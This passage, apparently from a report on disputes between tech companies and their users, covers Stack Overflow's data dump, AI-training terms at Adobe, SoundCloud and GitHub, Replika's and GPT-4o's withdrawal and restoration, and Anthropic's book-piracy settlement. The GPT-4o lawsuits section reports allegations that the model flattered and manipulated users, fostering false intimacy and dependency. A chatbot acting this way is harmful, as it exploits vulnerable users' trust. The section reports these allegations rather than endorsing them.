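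AMtwo listed five broken promises, including the founders' commitment to keep a copy of the data dump with a third party and a 2023 promise to ask users how they used the dump. The company had surveyed people only about the API. AMtwo also argued that restricting commercial use of the data would violate the licence. AMtwo had lost a job at the company and is hardly neutral, but the promises were public, so anyone could check them.

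All five complaints concern the data dump, and none is about new secret orders to moderators. The part of the settlement backed by a voting procedure seems to have lasted better than the part that rested on a public statement. However, the evidence is one critic's list from one dispute, and the company may simply have had more to gain from restricting data than from reopening the argument about moderation.

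Other protesters had stopped assuming the company was acting in good faith. *Save the data dump* called the company "the single biggest threat to the community" and asked people to share copies of the files. One highly ranked user told the network that the company was still selling the data for generative AI and only wanted to stop AI developers from getting it free. Chandrasekar's own position is close to this, but he sees the sales as a way to fund the community, while the protesters think the company is charging for work they gave away.

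Despite the restriction, volunteers put the December 2025 dump back on the Internet Archive. In the notes to *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31*, they allege that the company began inserting false data into its files in June 2025, apparently to trace copies, though they found none in the December release. In August 2024, a user asked for permission to host an archive copy and agreed not to train AI on it, but was still waiting for an answer a year later. The new rules were hardest on people who followed them, because an AI developer willing to ignore the conditions could copy the public web pages instead.

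### Why the fall in questions cannot measure trust

In December 2025 users asked 3,862 questions on Stack Overflow, 78% fewer than a year earlier, according to Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall*. A later count gives 3,314 for the same month, perhaps because moderators or users had since deleted some. By July 2026 the monthly figure was 1,442, down from a peak of 207,204 in March 2014. The decline may not reflect the community's opinion of the company.

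The dates do not fit that reading well. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* places the start of the decline around 2014, long before ChatGPT or the strike. The yearly totals in PPC Land fell by 41% in 2023, the year of the strike, by 49% in 2024, and by 73% in 2025. In 2025 the company had no dispute on the scale of 2023, but many more programmers had an AI assistant in their code editor.

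Research on ChatGPT's effect gives a better reason for caution. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes a preprint by Junlei Du and colleagues at Beijing Normal University, who studied seven Stack Exchange sites. On the sites where AI answers questions best, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by close to half once ChatGPT was available. Committed regulars barely changed. One company runs all seven sites, so general anger at it should have reduced participation on all of them. A fall concentrated where chatbots work best suggests that people had found another way to get answers. (Programmers may also have been angrier than other users, which the comparison would not fully rule out.)

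Newcomers are also the least likely to have followed the strike. Someone who asks a chatbot how to sort a list may never have heard of Monica or the data dump. In the company's 2026 survey of developers, quoted by Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), 64% said they visited less often for simple questions. The drop in visits shows that they no longer need the site for those questions, and they might still trust the company completely.

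Evidence about experienced contributors is less clear. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months and found that those with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with Du's finding that regulars held steady, although the two studies cover different sites and define their groups differently. The effects of AI and anger are also hardest to separate among high-reputation users, because they both answered the kinds of questions people stopped asking and had the most say in running the site. *Productivity gain, community strain* (Scholtz, Griva and colleagues, 2026) examines how the community responded to the company's own AI initiatives, which gave contributors a further reason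 to reconsider their work.

The question count also omits the answers and hours of moderation that the strikers withheld. Because it excludes deleted posts, it can rise when moderators stop deleting them. A better test would compare activity before and after the 2023 letter between people who signed it and similar users who did not.

Chandrasekar disputes that the count shows a failing company. "Stack is far from dead," he told ITPro in *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* (2026), arguing that the business has changed fundamentally since its busiest years. In October 2026 the company's head of community wrote that the public site was only one part of the company, and that the site's human-checked content still helped to train AI models. If so, the company now depends less on each day's new questions than it did in 2023. Moderators could still strike, but far fewer posts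 would go unattended.

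## Training on customers' work at Adobe, SoundCloud and GitHub

Customers of Adobe, SoundCloud and GitHub worried that a company they relied on to store or process their work would train its own AI on it. Adobe, which makes Photoshop, rewrote its terms of service in June 2024. SoundCloud, where musicians upload their tracks, did the same in May 2025. In 2026 GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, kept its policy of training on data from individual users of its coding assistant, Copilot, despite their objections.

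All three companies need permission to handle customers' files, because streaming a song or displaying a thumbnail of a photograph involves copying the work, and copyright law generally reserves copying to the owner. Their terms of service therefore include a licence from the customer. Lawyers often draft such licences broadly to cover features the company hasn't built yet, so a customer may not be able to tell whether the licence permits training.

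### Adobe's licence

Adobe changed its terms on 17 February 2024, and most customers didn't notice. In June it showed them a pop-up that required them to accept the terms again before they could keep using the software. Thacker (2024) reported on the graphics news site CG Channel that many users learned only then that Adobe could access their work, and that the pop-up didn't explain how or why it would.

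Adobe's terms gave it a licence "to use, reproduce, publicly display, distribute, modify, create derivative works based on" users' content, according to Malwarebytes' *Adobe clarifies Terms of Service change* (2024). Adobe could also pass these rights on to others. An online gallery needs most of these rights, but the same words could describe copying a designer's files into a training set, and many users suspected that this was the purpose.

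According to Windows Report's *Adobe clarifies Terms of Service update*, Adobe first said it had wanted to be clearer about moderation because the spread of generative AI had led it to have more people review submitted content. Adobe added that it did not train Firefly, its family of generative models, on customers' content and did not claim to own their work. It left the licence unchanged, so customers had only the company's word. On 10 June Adobe promised to put the denial into the terms and make it "a legal obligation on Adobe".

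Adobe published the revised terms on 18 June. Its chief strategy officer, Scott Belsky, insisted in Axios' *Adobe codifies pledge not to train AI on customer data* (2024) that the company had never planned to train on customers' work or take ownership of it. Adobe needed access to the work for tasks such as making thumbnails.

Adobe promised that it "will not use your Local or Cloud Content to train generative AI", according to No Film School's *Here’s Adobe’s Updated Terms of Service and Stance on AI*. This covers files on a designer's own computer and on Adobe's servers. It does not cover pictures submitted to Adobe Stock, its stock image marketplace, which Adobe uses to train Firefly. Adobe says that it has a separate licence for those pictures and pays the contributors. The promise also does not cover models that only sort or label photographs, because they are not generative AI. Adobe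 does train on customer data in some test versions of new features, but customers have to opt in, according to PetaPixel's *Adobe’s Terms of Use Controversy Provided an Opportunity to Improve* (2024).

Adobe's new terms came with plain-language notes, including one stating that the licence does not permit Adobe to train generative AI on customers' content. PetaPixel pointed out that these notes are not part of the legal agreement, but Adobe also put the commitment in two numbered sections of the terms themselves, so a customer could in principle enforce it as a contract. Its main weakness is that Adobe writes the contract and can change it. The February revision had been in force for more than three months before most customers heard of it.

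If Adobe's account is accurate, it had not trained on customers' work, so it had no such training to stop or make up for. Designers gained a promise that it would not do so in the future. Their continued use of Photoshop does not show that they believed this promise, because anyone with a deadline had to accept the pop-up to open the program.

### SoundCloud's narrower promise

From February 2024, SoundCloud's terms provided that uploads "may be used to inform, train, develop or serve as input to" AI as part of the service, unless a separate agreement ruled this out. Critics noticed the clause in May 2025, and Music Business Worldwide's *SoundCloud ‘fixes’ AI policy following backlash* describes the weekend of protest that followed.

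On 14 May SoundCloud's chief executive, Eliah Seton, conceded in an open letter that the language "was too broad and wasn't clear enough". Seton wrote that SoundCloud had meant to cover tools for recommending songs, tagging tracks and detecting fraud. He added that the company had never trained AI models on artists' content and did not build generative AI tools.

SoundCloud deleted the sentence and promised instead not to train generative models "that aim to replicate or synthesize your voice, music, or likeness" unless the artist opts in. Ed Newton-Rex, the campaigner who had criticized OpenAI's Media Manager, had written that week that opt-outs from generative AI training were "hugely unfair to musicians". The change of default was a real gain because it protects musicians who never read the terms.

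Newton-Rex objected that the promise was still too narrow. If a pianist uploaded her recordings and SoundCloud trained a model on them to produce background music for videos, the company could argue that the model did not aim to replicate her music, even if video makers used it instead of hiring her. She would then have to prove what the model was for, and SoundCloud would have most of the evidence.

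SoundCloud had a legitimate reason not to forbid all training, because systems that recommend songs or catch fraud may need to learn from uploads. But it could have promised not to train any generative model without consent and still trained those systems. Seton's letter was broader than the clause in one respect, since it committed SoundCloud to base "any use of AI" on consent, transparency and artist control, but an artist would have more trouble enforcing a letter than a contract term.

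The next paragraph of the same terms gives much stronger protection to companies that supply music under separate agreements. Neither SoundCloud nor anyone else may use these companies' recordings, artwork, lyrics or metadata to develop any AI technology, whatever its purpose, without the owner's permission. Independent musicians who rely on the standard terms get a promise from SoundCloud alone, and it covers only one class of model.

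### Public code in GitHub Copilot

Programmers' complaints about GitHub began over the use of work they had chosen to make public. Copilot, released in 2021, suggests code as a programmer types. According to the federal appeals court opinion in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (Miller, 2026), GitHub developed Copilot with OpenAI, and their models learned from millions of software projects on GitHub.

Much of that code carries an open-source licence, which lets anyone reuse it on certain conditions. A common condition is attribution, meaning copies must include the author's name and copyright notice. If Copilot reproduces someone's function without the notice, the author loses the credit she asked for in return for free use. The programmer who accepts the suggestion may also break her licence without knowing it exists.

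In 2022 the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free software, stopped using GitHub and urged others to leave. FOSSlife's *Software Freedom Conservancy Issues Call to Give Up GitHub* reports that the group objected to licence infringement and to GitHub selling Copilot for profit. The Conservancy offered to help its member projects move, and would accept new ones only if they had a long-term plan to leave GitHub. It did not require existing members to leave, which suggests it expected the move to be hard.

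GitHub added two features that address copying. Users of Copilot can block suggestions that match public code. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot then compares each suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in all, with public code on GitHub and hides matches and near matches. Users who allow matches can see which repositories contain the code, along with any licence, so that they can give credit.

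Both features reduce the chance that someone will copy code unknowingly, but they remove nothing from the training data. They also leave the choice to the person receiving the code, so an author cannot turn on the filter for everyone who might be shown her function. Code references help only if the user follows them up, and a suggestion that changes enough of the original may not register as a match.

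A group of anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2022. Judge Jon Tigar dismissed many of their claims, including fraud, in May 2023, as Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub* records. After further amendments, two claims for breach of contract remained, along with one under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that forbids intentionally removing copyright notices and similar information from a work.

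Tigar also dismissed the claim about copyright notices, and on 16 September 2026 the appeals court agreed. Miller accepted that the programmers faced a substantial enough risk of harm to bring the claim. But the court held that Copilot does not remove the notice from an existing copy, because it writes new code that never contained the notice. By the same reasoning, someone who types out a chapter of a book from memory and leaves off the author's name has not removed the name, though they might still infringe copyright, which would be a different claim.

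The court refused to consider the programmers' second theory, about the "input" side of the models, because they had forfeited it. The appeal also did not cover the two contract claims. The ruling therefore does not settle whether GitHub and OpenAI were entitled to train on open-source code, but it leaves authors who want credit with fewer ways to insist on it.

Some advocates for programmers welcomed the appeals court's ruling, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that had filed a brief in the case. Mullin (2026) wrote in the group's article *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* that the court had stopped a narrow rule from becoming a new source of liability. Programmers adapt each other's code all the time, so a broader rule about missing notices could also be used against them.

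### GitHub's 2026 default

On 25 March 2026, GitHub announced that from 24 April it would train on the data people produce while using Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans, unless they opted out. It excluded Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise. A writer for Classmethod, a Japanese technology company, had checked Copilot's licence terms on 3 March and found a clear statement that GitHub would not use data from any plan for training.

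The data includes what users type to Copilot, the suggestions they accept, the code around their cursor, and the names and arrangement of their files. GitHub may share it with Microsoft, but not with outside AI developers for their own training, according to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). GitHub may keep the data for up to five years, though often for less, according to The New Stack's *GitHub will train AI models on your Copilot data* (2026).

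GitHub promised not to train on private repositories "at rest", a phrase it says it chose deliberately. A repository is a project's collection of files. If a programmer asks Copilot to fix a function in a private project, GitHub may train on the function and the code sent with it. Files she doesn't open with Copilot stay out of the training data. Someone who uses Copilot all day could therefore gradually reveal much of a private project without GitHub breaking its promise. In a popular thread on the forum Hacker News, *If you don't opt out by Apr 24 GitHub will train*, the user vmg12 warned that GitHub would use private repositories. vmg12 missed this distinction but was right that private code could be used for training.

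GitHub argued that data from real use is better for training. It had trained its first models on public data and hand-written samples. Over the previous year it had added data from Microsoft employees, and programmers then accepted more of Copilot's suggestions in several languages. GitHub also said that its approach matched industry practice, and that people who opted out would keep all of Copilot's features.

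These results make it plausible that the data is useful, though GitHub didn't publish the size of the improvement, but they don't show that GitHub needed to collect the data by default. GitHub counts more than 26 million users, so if only 2% agreed, it would have data from over half a million people. Volunteers may differ from typical users, for instance by working mostly on hobby projects, but GitHub could have offered something in return to attract others. One user in its discussion thread suggested a discount for people on paid plans, according to Tenki, which sells a code-review tool and so has an interest in pointing out Copilot's faults. Another pointed to OpenAI, which gives free use of its models to customers who opt in to sharing data.

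The investor Brad Feld argued in *opt out is not consent* (2026) that GitHub should have asked for consent first. He called it hypocritical to protect companies by contract while leaving individual programmers to find the opt-out setting. Users also complained that the email announcing the change didn't link directly to the setting. Opting out stops only future collection, so anyone who opted out in June had already supplied several weeks of data.

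The Copilot user controls the setting but may be working on someone else's code. Tenki describes a contractor with personal and client projects who must make one choice for all of them. GitHub excludes repositories owned by its enterprise customers, but a small client may not be one. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* responded by barring personal Copilot plans from university code unless the user turns off training and gets written approval. The university could set this rule for its own staff, but a contractor's client may not think to do the same.

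GitHub was more open than SoundCloud about its plans but conceded less. It gave users a month's notice of the change through an email and a banner on the site, and one Reddit user thanked it for not making the change silently. It also kept the choices of people who had already turned off an older data-collection setting. SoundCloud's customers found out about a broader clause more than a year after it took effect.

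The protest does not seem to have changed the default. Brethof AI's undated *GitHub Copilot in VS Code review* describes the same opt-out rule and applies it to another plan, Max, which GitHub's March announcement did not list. GitHub had warned in March that the list of products might grow.

### Why GitHub did not yield

GitHub treated companies differently because, as it acknowledged, its contracts with Business and Enterprise customers prohibit training on their Copilot data. A commenter quoted by The New Stack said that Slack, Notion and Figma make similar exceptions for large customers. The exclusion also kept large employers out of the dispute, since they had nothing to lose from the new default. Protecting the largest customers may make it easier for a company to ignore the rest, but SoundCloud gave in to independent musicians even though its old clause had exempted suppliers with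 separate agreements.

The difficulty of leaving GitHub may be another reason, but it can't explain the difference by itself. A programmer can copy a repository to another site quickly, but its contributors, discussions and incoming links don't move with it automatically. Leaving is also hard for Adobe's customers, who have years of Photoshop files and clients who expect that format, yet Adobe rewrote its terms. GitHub users angry enough to cancel also had an easier option. They could turn off training in a few minutes and keep using Copilot, which solved their own problem and took some pressure off GitHub.

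There is little evidence that people left. In September 2025, months before the new policy, a developer named McClure said that open-source programmers had gone from complaining about Copilot to "actively moving away from GitHub". Slashdot's *Some Angry GitHub Users Are Rebelling Against GitHub's Forced Copilot AI Features*, which reported the remark, gives no count of projects that moved. McClure was also talking about unwanted AI features and GitHub's closer integration with Microsoft. Measuring the effect of the 2026 policy would require comparing cancellations by individual subscribers with those by business customers, before and after 25 March. The share of users who opted out would also help.

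The visible protest was small for a service of GitHub's size. HotHardware's *GitHub Reverses Course And Will Train AI On Your Copilot Data* counted 172 downvotes and 66 mostly negative comments on GitHub's discussion thread, or about one downvote for every 150,000 users. The Hacker News thread drew 503 points within about an hour. These early counts exclude people who complained elsewhere or opted out without commenting, but they gave GitHub little reason to expect mass cancellations.

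The companies' responses probably depended more on what they stood to give up. Adobe and SoundCloud both said that they had not trained generative AI on customers' work and had no plans to. Adobe also promoted Firefly as a product of licensed and public-domain material, so its promise supported its marketing. GitHub had already tested the data on its models, liked the results and wanted more, so yielding would have meant giving up data it valued. This explanation relies on the companies' own accounts of their plans, and three disputes are too few to rule out other explanations, such as differences in how executives judge bad publicity.

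One commenter in the Hacker News thread had argued since 2023 that any company able to read its customers' data will eventually rewrite its terms to train on it, because "the incentives are too strong to resist". Adobe and SoundCloud instead promised to limit such training, but both companies said they did not want the data for generative AI at the time. Their promises would be harder to keep if that changed.

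## Replika and GPT-4o, withdrawn and restored

Users of Replika and ChatGPT objected when a company took away a chatbot they relied on, whereas Adobe's and GitHub's customers worried about what a company would take from their files. A chatbot runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can change how it behaves for everyone overnight, and users can't keep a copy of the old version. They may still have their saved conversations, but new replies come from a different model. People who used the chatbot for work lose prompts and habits that suited it, and those who confided in it every evening may feel that a friend has turned cold or died.

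### Replika's 2023 update

Replika, made by the company Luka, lets people create an AI companion and talk to it as a friend, partner or spouse. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that roughly half of its users had a romantic relationship with their companion. Erotic role-play required a subscription, which cost $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life.

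On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. Replika tightened its age checks and, without warning, removed erotic role-play for users in every country, so companions that used to flirt back now replied, "let's change the subject".

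Users wrote on Reddit that they felt rejected and heartbroken, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention services. Startup Daily compared their grief to that of romance scam victims, who are often more upset about losing the relationship than the money. On 24 March, seven weeks after the change, Luka let everyone who had signed up before 1 February return to the earlier version, including the role-play.

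The cut-off date restored what earlier users had lost without offering it to new users. It did not exclude minors who had joined before then, so addressing the regulator's concern now depended on the age checks.

### How much the option to go back helped

De Freitas, of Harvard Business School, and his co-authors used surveys and experiments to measure these attachments. The 101 Replika users in one survey rated their companion above a close friend but below a close family member for closeness, support and satisfaction. Another 120 users imagined losing various things and rated how much they would mourn each one out of 100. Replika averaged 64, a favourite brand 47 and a pet 75. Both groups came from Replika forums, and Replika's chief executive helped to distribute the second survey, so the participants were probably more attached than most users.

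To study the 2023 update, the researchers collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February of that year and used software to classify their mood. Negative posts rose from about 23 per day before the change to 141 per day after it. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total, and posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321. Negative posts did not rise similarly at the same time in 2022. The posts end almost a month before Luka's reversal, so the study could not measure whether the reversal relieved users' distress.

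In an experiment that tested the remedy more directly, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Some read that their companion had become cold and rejected them, while others read that it hadn't changed. Half of the participants also read that they could return to the original. Among those with a cold companion, this option lowered average mourning from 51 to 39 out of 100. People whose companion hadn't changed averaged 8 without the option, so it closed a little over a quarter of the gap.

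Imagining an update is much milder than losing a companion after several years, and Replika's users waited seven weeks for their option. Still, the result suggests that a company can't undo the harm of a sudden change simply by reversing it. In another experiment, with 302 users, an update that only improved the companion's understanding of language raised average mourning from 14 to 21. A developer may therefore distress its users with a change it considers an improvement.

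### OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o and brings it back

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. It was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* by the independent researcher Yiwen Wu (2026). On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, and during the launch presentation had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Older models disappeared from a user's menu as soon as the account received GPT-5, and old conversations reopened in GPT-5.

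OpenAI reasonably wanted to spare users from having to choose a model. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) explains that the menu of models confused people, and that many had stayed with GPT-4o only because it was the default. GPT-5 was meant to pick a suitable model for each request.

Many users were furious. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes complaints about broken workflows and a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression. On 8 August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Reddit users that the company would bring the model back for Plus subscribers and "watch usage to determine how long to support it". By 12 August, GPT-4o was available to all paying customers. Altman wrote, "If we ever do deprecate it, we will give plenty of notice."

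Altman also said that suddenly withdrawing models people "depended on in their workflows" was a mistake. He described users' emotional attachment in the same post but did not apologize for disrupting it. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that not continuing to offer GPT-4o was "a miss", according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to keep 4o model after user backlash* (2025). In an interview published as *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*, Turley promised to tell users when and how any retirement would happen, "just like we do in the API and on our enterprise plans".

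OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers, and even they did not always get it. In September 2025 OpenAI began sending some sensitive or emotional conversations to another model, regardless of which model the user had selected. A subscriber who chose GPT-4o and wrote about a bereavement might get a reply from GPT-5. The restoration was therefore least complete for people who wanted GPT-4o for emotional support.

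### What the #keep4o campaign asked for

Users organized on X under the hashtag #keep4o. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025), the earliest analysis of the protest, covers 150 posts from 8 and 9 August, most of them from X. Naito and an AI model classified the posts separately, and Naito settled the disagreements. Attachment to GPT-4o appeared in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Naito attributes the gap to culture, but the sample was small and he did not adjust for other differences between the two groups.

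In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts, dated 6 to 14 August. Two researchers read and coded every post. About 27% expressed attachment and 13% described practical dependence, such as a creative business built around the model, with some posts expressing both. One user, who had named the chatbot Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Lai argues that such users could complain but could not really leave, because they believed their companion existed only on OpenAI's servers.

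Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely to make claims about users' rights (28% versus 15%), but not clearly more likely to express grief. Lai concludes that being forced to switch helped turn private complaints into collective protest. The figures fit that explanation but can't establish it, because someone writing about users' rights would probably mention choice anyway.

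Users kept campaigning after OpenAI restored GPT-4o. Wu collected 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026 and classified them with GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the disputed model. In 46% of the 27,560 posts containing a demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and in 42% they wanted access to GPT-4o. Only 1% asked for compensation or similar redress. Wu had not yet tested how reliably the software classified demands, so the order of the top two is provisional, though both were far more common than demands for compensation.

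*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of psychological safety in OpenAI's models, interprets the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement of the new model's abilities. The studies of the posts support only part of this. Attachment was more common than practical dependence in Lai's sample, but asking for notice or an explanation is reasonable however the user feels about the model. The studies cannot show how many ChatGPT users missed GPT-4o, because they cover only people who posted about it.

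### The retirement of February 2026

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that feedback from GPT-4o's users had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had more personality and let people adjust how warm and enthusiastic the models were. It added that "only 0.1% of users" still chose GPT-4o each day.

OpenAI did not specify which users it had counted. If it counted everyone who used ChatGPT, it included many people who could not choose GPT-4o, because only paying customers had that option. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so if half of them used it on a given day, 0.1% would be 350,000 people.

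A daily figure also leaves out subscribers who used GPT-4o only at weekends, and even paying customers had to pick it over the default. The figure supports OpenAI's argument that most customers would not notice the change, but it is a poor measure of how many people wanted GPT-4o and doesn't show how much the remaining users depended on it.

ChatGPT's individual subscribers had 15 days' notice. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April in Custom GPTs, which are chatbots customers set up for a particular purpose. Developers who used the model through the API had longer still. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14*, published on 20 October 2026, reports that GPT-4o will leave the API on 14 January 2027, which gives them at least 12 weeks' notice.

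However, users who moved to the API could not get back quite the same model they had used in ChatGPT. The API had offered an updated version of GPT-4o that matched ChatGPT's, but OpenAI removed it on 17 February. Wu notes that the most recent fixed version still available dated from November 2024.

Turley had offered the API as the standard for notice, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* explains that notice gives API customers time to compare replacements, test them and switch. Individual subscribers needed time for the same things. Platformer had argued after the first removal that people deserved at least several months' notice. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it would retire three Claude 3 models and shut them down two months later. Notice gives people time to prepare, but it doesn't prevent grief, and about 200 people still attended a mock funeral for Claude 3 in San Francisco.

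### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

While some users campaigned to keep GPT-4o, other people sued OpenAI over harm they said the model had done to them or their relatives. Lawyers filed seven suits on 6 November 2025 on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was excessively flattering and psychologically manipulative, according to 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, a Japanese website that records such disputes. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the complaints.

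Austin Gordon died in October 2025 at the age of 40, two months after OpenAI restored GPT-4o to paying users. His mother, Stephanie Gray, sued over his death in January 2026. Her complaint alleges that the model's flattery, humanlike manner and memory of earlier conversations created a false intimacy. *Tell Everyone* (Cole, 2026) reports that the chatbot called Gordon "Seeker" and promised that he could keep talking to it "no matter what you do".

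Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI on 16 October 2026. It expects the suits to join a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco over the design and release of GPT-4o. The plaintiffs there must show that the design contributed to each injury or death, which is hard when a person also had other problems. To attribute harm to the restoration in particular, they would need to show which model the person was using after August 2025 and how it responded.

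Critics of the restoration have a good argument even if some of the lawsuits fail. OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. Shortly before releasing GPT-5, the company admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize "signs of delusion or emotional dependency". If a chatbot can make people dependent on it, their pleas to keep it are weak evidence that it is good for them. Charging for access didn't screen out vulnerable people. Naito adds that attachment makes later safety changes harder, since users experience them as the loss of a companion.

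GPT-4o's defenders can reply that removing it was dangerous too. Some users credited it with helping them through depression, and the Replika posts suggest that a sudden change can worsen people's mental health. They can add that most users were not plaintiffs, and that adults are entitled to decide for themselves whom or what to confide in. Some users resented being treated as deluded. In November 2025 a member of OpenAI's technical staff posted about GPT-4o, "I hope it dies soon," which is unlikely to have persuaded them that the company took their loss seriously.

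If a model contributes to users' risk of death, that is a stronger reason to retire it than users' affection is to keep it. But it doesn't justify retiring the model overnight unless the danger is so immediate that waiting would be worse. The people most dependent on GPT-4o may have been at risk both from using it and from losing it suddenly. A fixed end date several months away, with stronger safeguards in the meantime and help finding other support, would have served them better. OpenAI's rerouting of sensitive conversations was a partial step in this direction, though many campaigners objected that it interfered with the model they had chosen.

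When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement in January 2026, it cited low usage and better replacements, and did not mention the lawsuits or any danger from the model. If safety was part of the reason, users deserved to know, so they could weigh the risk instead of arguing about whether 0.1% was a fair count of GPT-4o's users.

### Why the restoration was a postponement

OpenAI's reversal lasted six months. Altman had said from the first day that its length would depend on usage, so ending it did not break a promise. But the company had also promised "plenty of notice", and 15 days was little notice, especially when business customers and developers got more. Subscribers had known since August that GPT-4o might be withdrawn, but they did not know when, and they had reason to hope that it would stay as long as people used it.

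The delay still gave paying customers time to adapt their work, and OpenAI used it to change its newer models in response to their complaints. For the second retirement, OpenAI also provided a date, an explanation and settings for adjusting the replacement's tone. The Decoder doubted in *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) that those settings would satisfy the model's admirers, and the campaign peaked that month.

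Luka's reversal came closer to a repair than OpenAI's, because it covered everyone who had joined before the cut-off date, while OpenAI never gave GPT-4o back to free users. Neither reversal made up for the distress users had suffered. Continued subscriptions would not show that OpenAI had regained users' trust, since for six months paying was the only way to use GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

Some campaigners have since stopped relying on OpenAI to keep the model running. In October 2026, a supporter known as BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). With the weights, people could run GPT-4o on their own or rented computers, and no company could withdraw it again, even if the plaintiffs turned out to be right.

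## Anthropic's payment to authors for pirated books

The artists who objected to Stable Diffusion have received no money for past training, but Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, agreed in 2025 to pay authors and their publishers $1.5 billion. The payment is compensation for Anthropic's downloading of books from pirate websites, not for training AI on them, so it resolves only part of many authors' complaint.

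### How Anthropic got the books

Anthropic bought and scanned some printed books, and downloaded millions more from Library Genesis (LibGen) and Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi), two online collections of illegally copied books. In August 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued the company in a federal court in San Francisco. Their lawyers, Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser, write in their *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026) that Anthropic did not disclose its use of the two libraries until March 2025, just before the main arguments in the case.

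The writers brought a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint and the result binds all who don't opt out. Anthropic's main defence was fair use, which allows some unlicensed copying, depending on factors such as its purpose and its effect on the market for the original.

Judge William Alsup accepted half of that defence on 23 June 2025. He held that Anthropic made fair use of the books it had bought and scanned when it trained its models on them. But he refused to rule in its favour on the books from the pirate libraries LibGen and PiLiMi, so it might still owe damages for downloading them.

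### Why half a ruling was enough

American copyright law lets courts award damages for each infringed work, even if the owner can't prove a loss. The usual minimum is $750 per work, and the maximum for wilful infringement is $150,000. The lawyers eventually counted 482,460 eligible books, so losing at trial could have cost Anthropic between $362 million and $72 billion. Michigan Public's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5B to settle lawsuit over pirated chatbot training* (2025) reports that the company valued itself at $183 billion that September but expected only $5 billion in sales for the year.

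These sums became a serious threat on 17 July, when Alsup allowed the three writers to represent the other owners. He had set the trial for 1 December. Anthropic tried to appeal, warning that the order "sounds the death knell of the litigation", according to Daily Journal's *Anthropic reaches settlement in landmark copyright class action*. The company agreed to settle less than six weeks after the order.

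The authors had reasons to settle too. If the appeals court had broken up the class, each of them would have had to sue alone. A jury might have rejected their claim, and even a huge award might have been overturned, because courts have questioned whether very large totals of fixed damages are constitutional. The settlement gave Anthropic certainty and also prevented authors who settled from appealing the half of Alsup's ruling that the company had won.

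### The terms

Alsup gave preliminary approval in September 2025, after asking the two sides 34 questions. He has since retired, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). Anthropic must pay $1.5 billion plus interest, or about $3,000 per book before costs, and gets nothing back if owners don't claim their share.

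Only the 482,460 books on an agreed list qualify for payment. Each has an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, and its owner registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication. The registration also had to come either before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accused Anthropic of downloading more than seven million books. The list is less than 7% of that number, though the pirate libraries presumably held several copies of many books.

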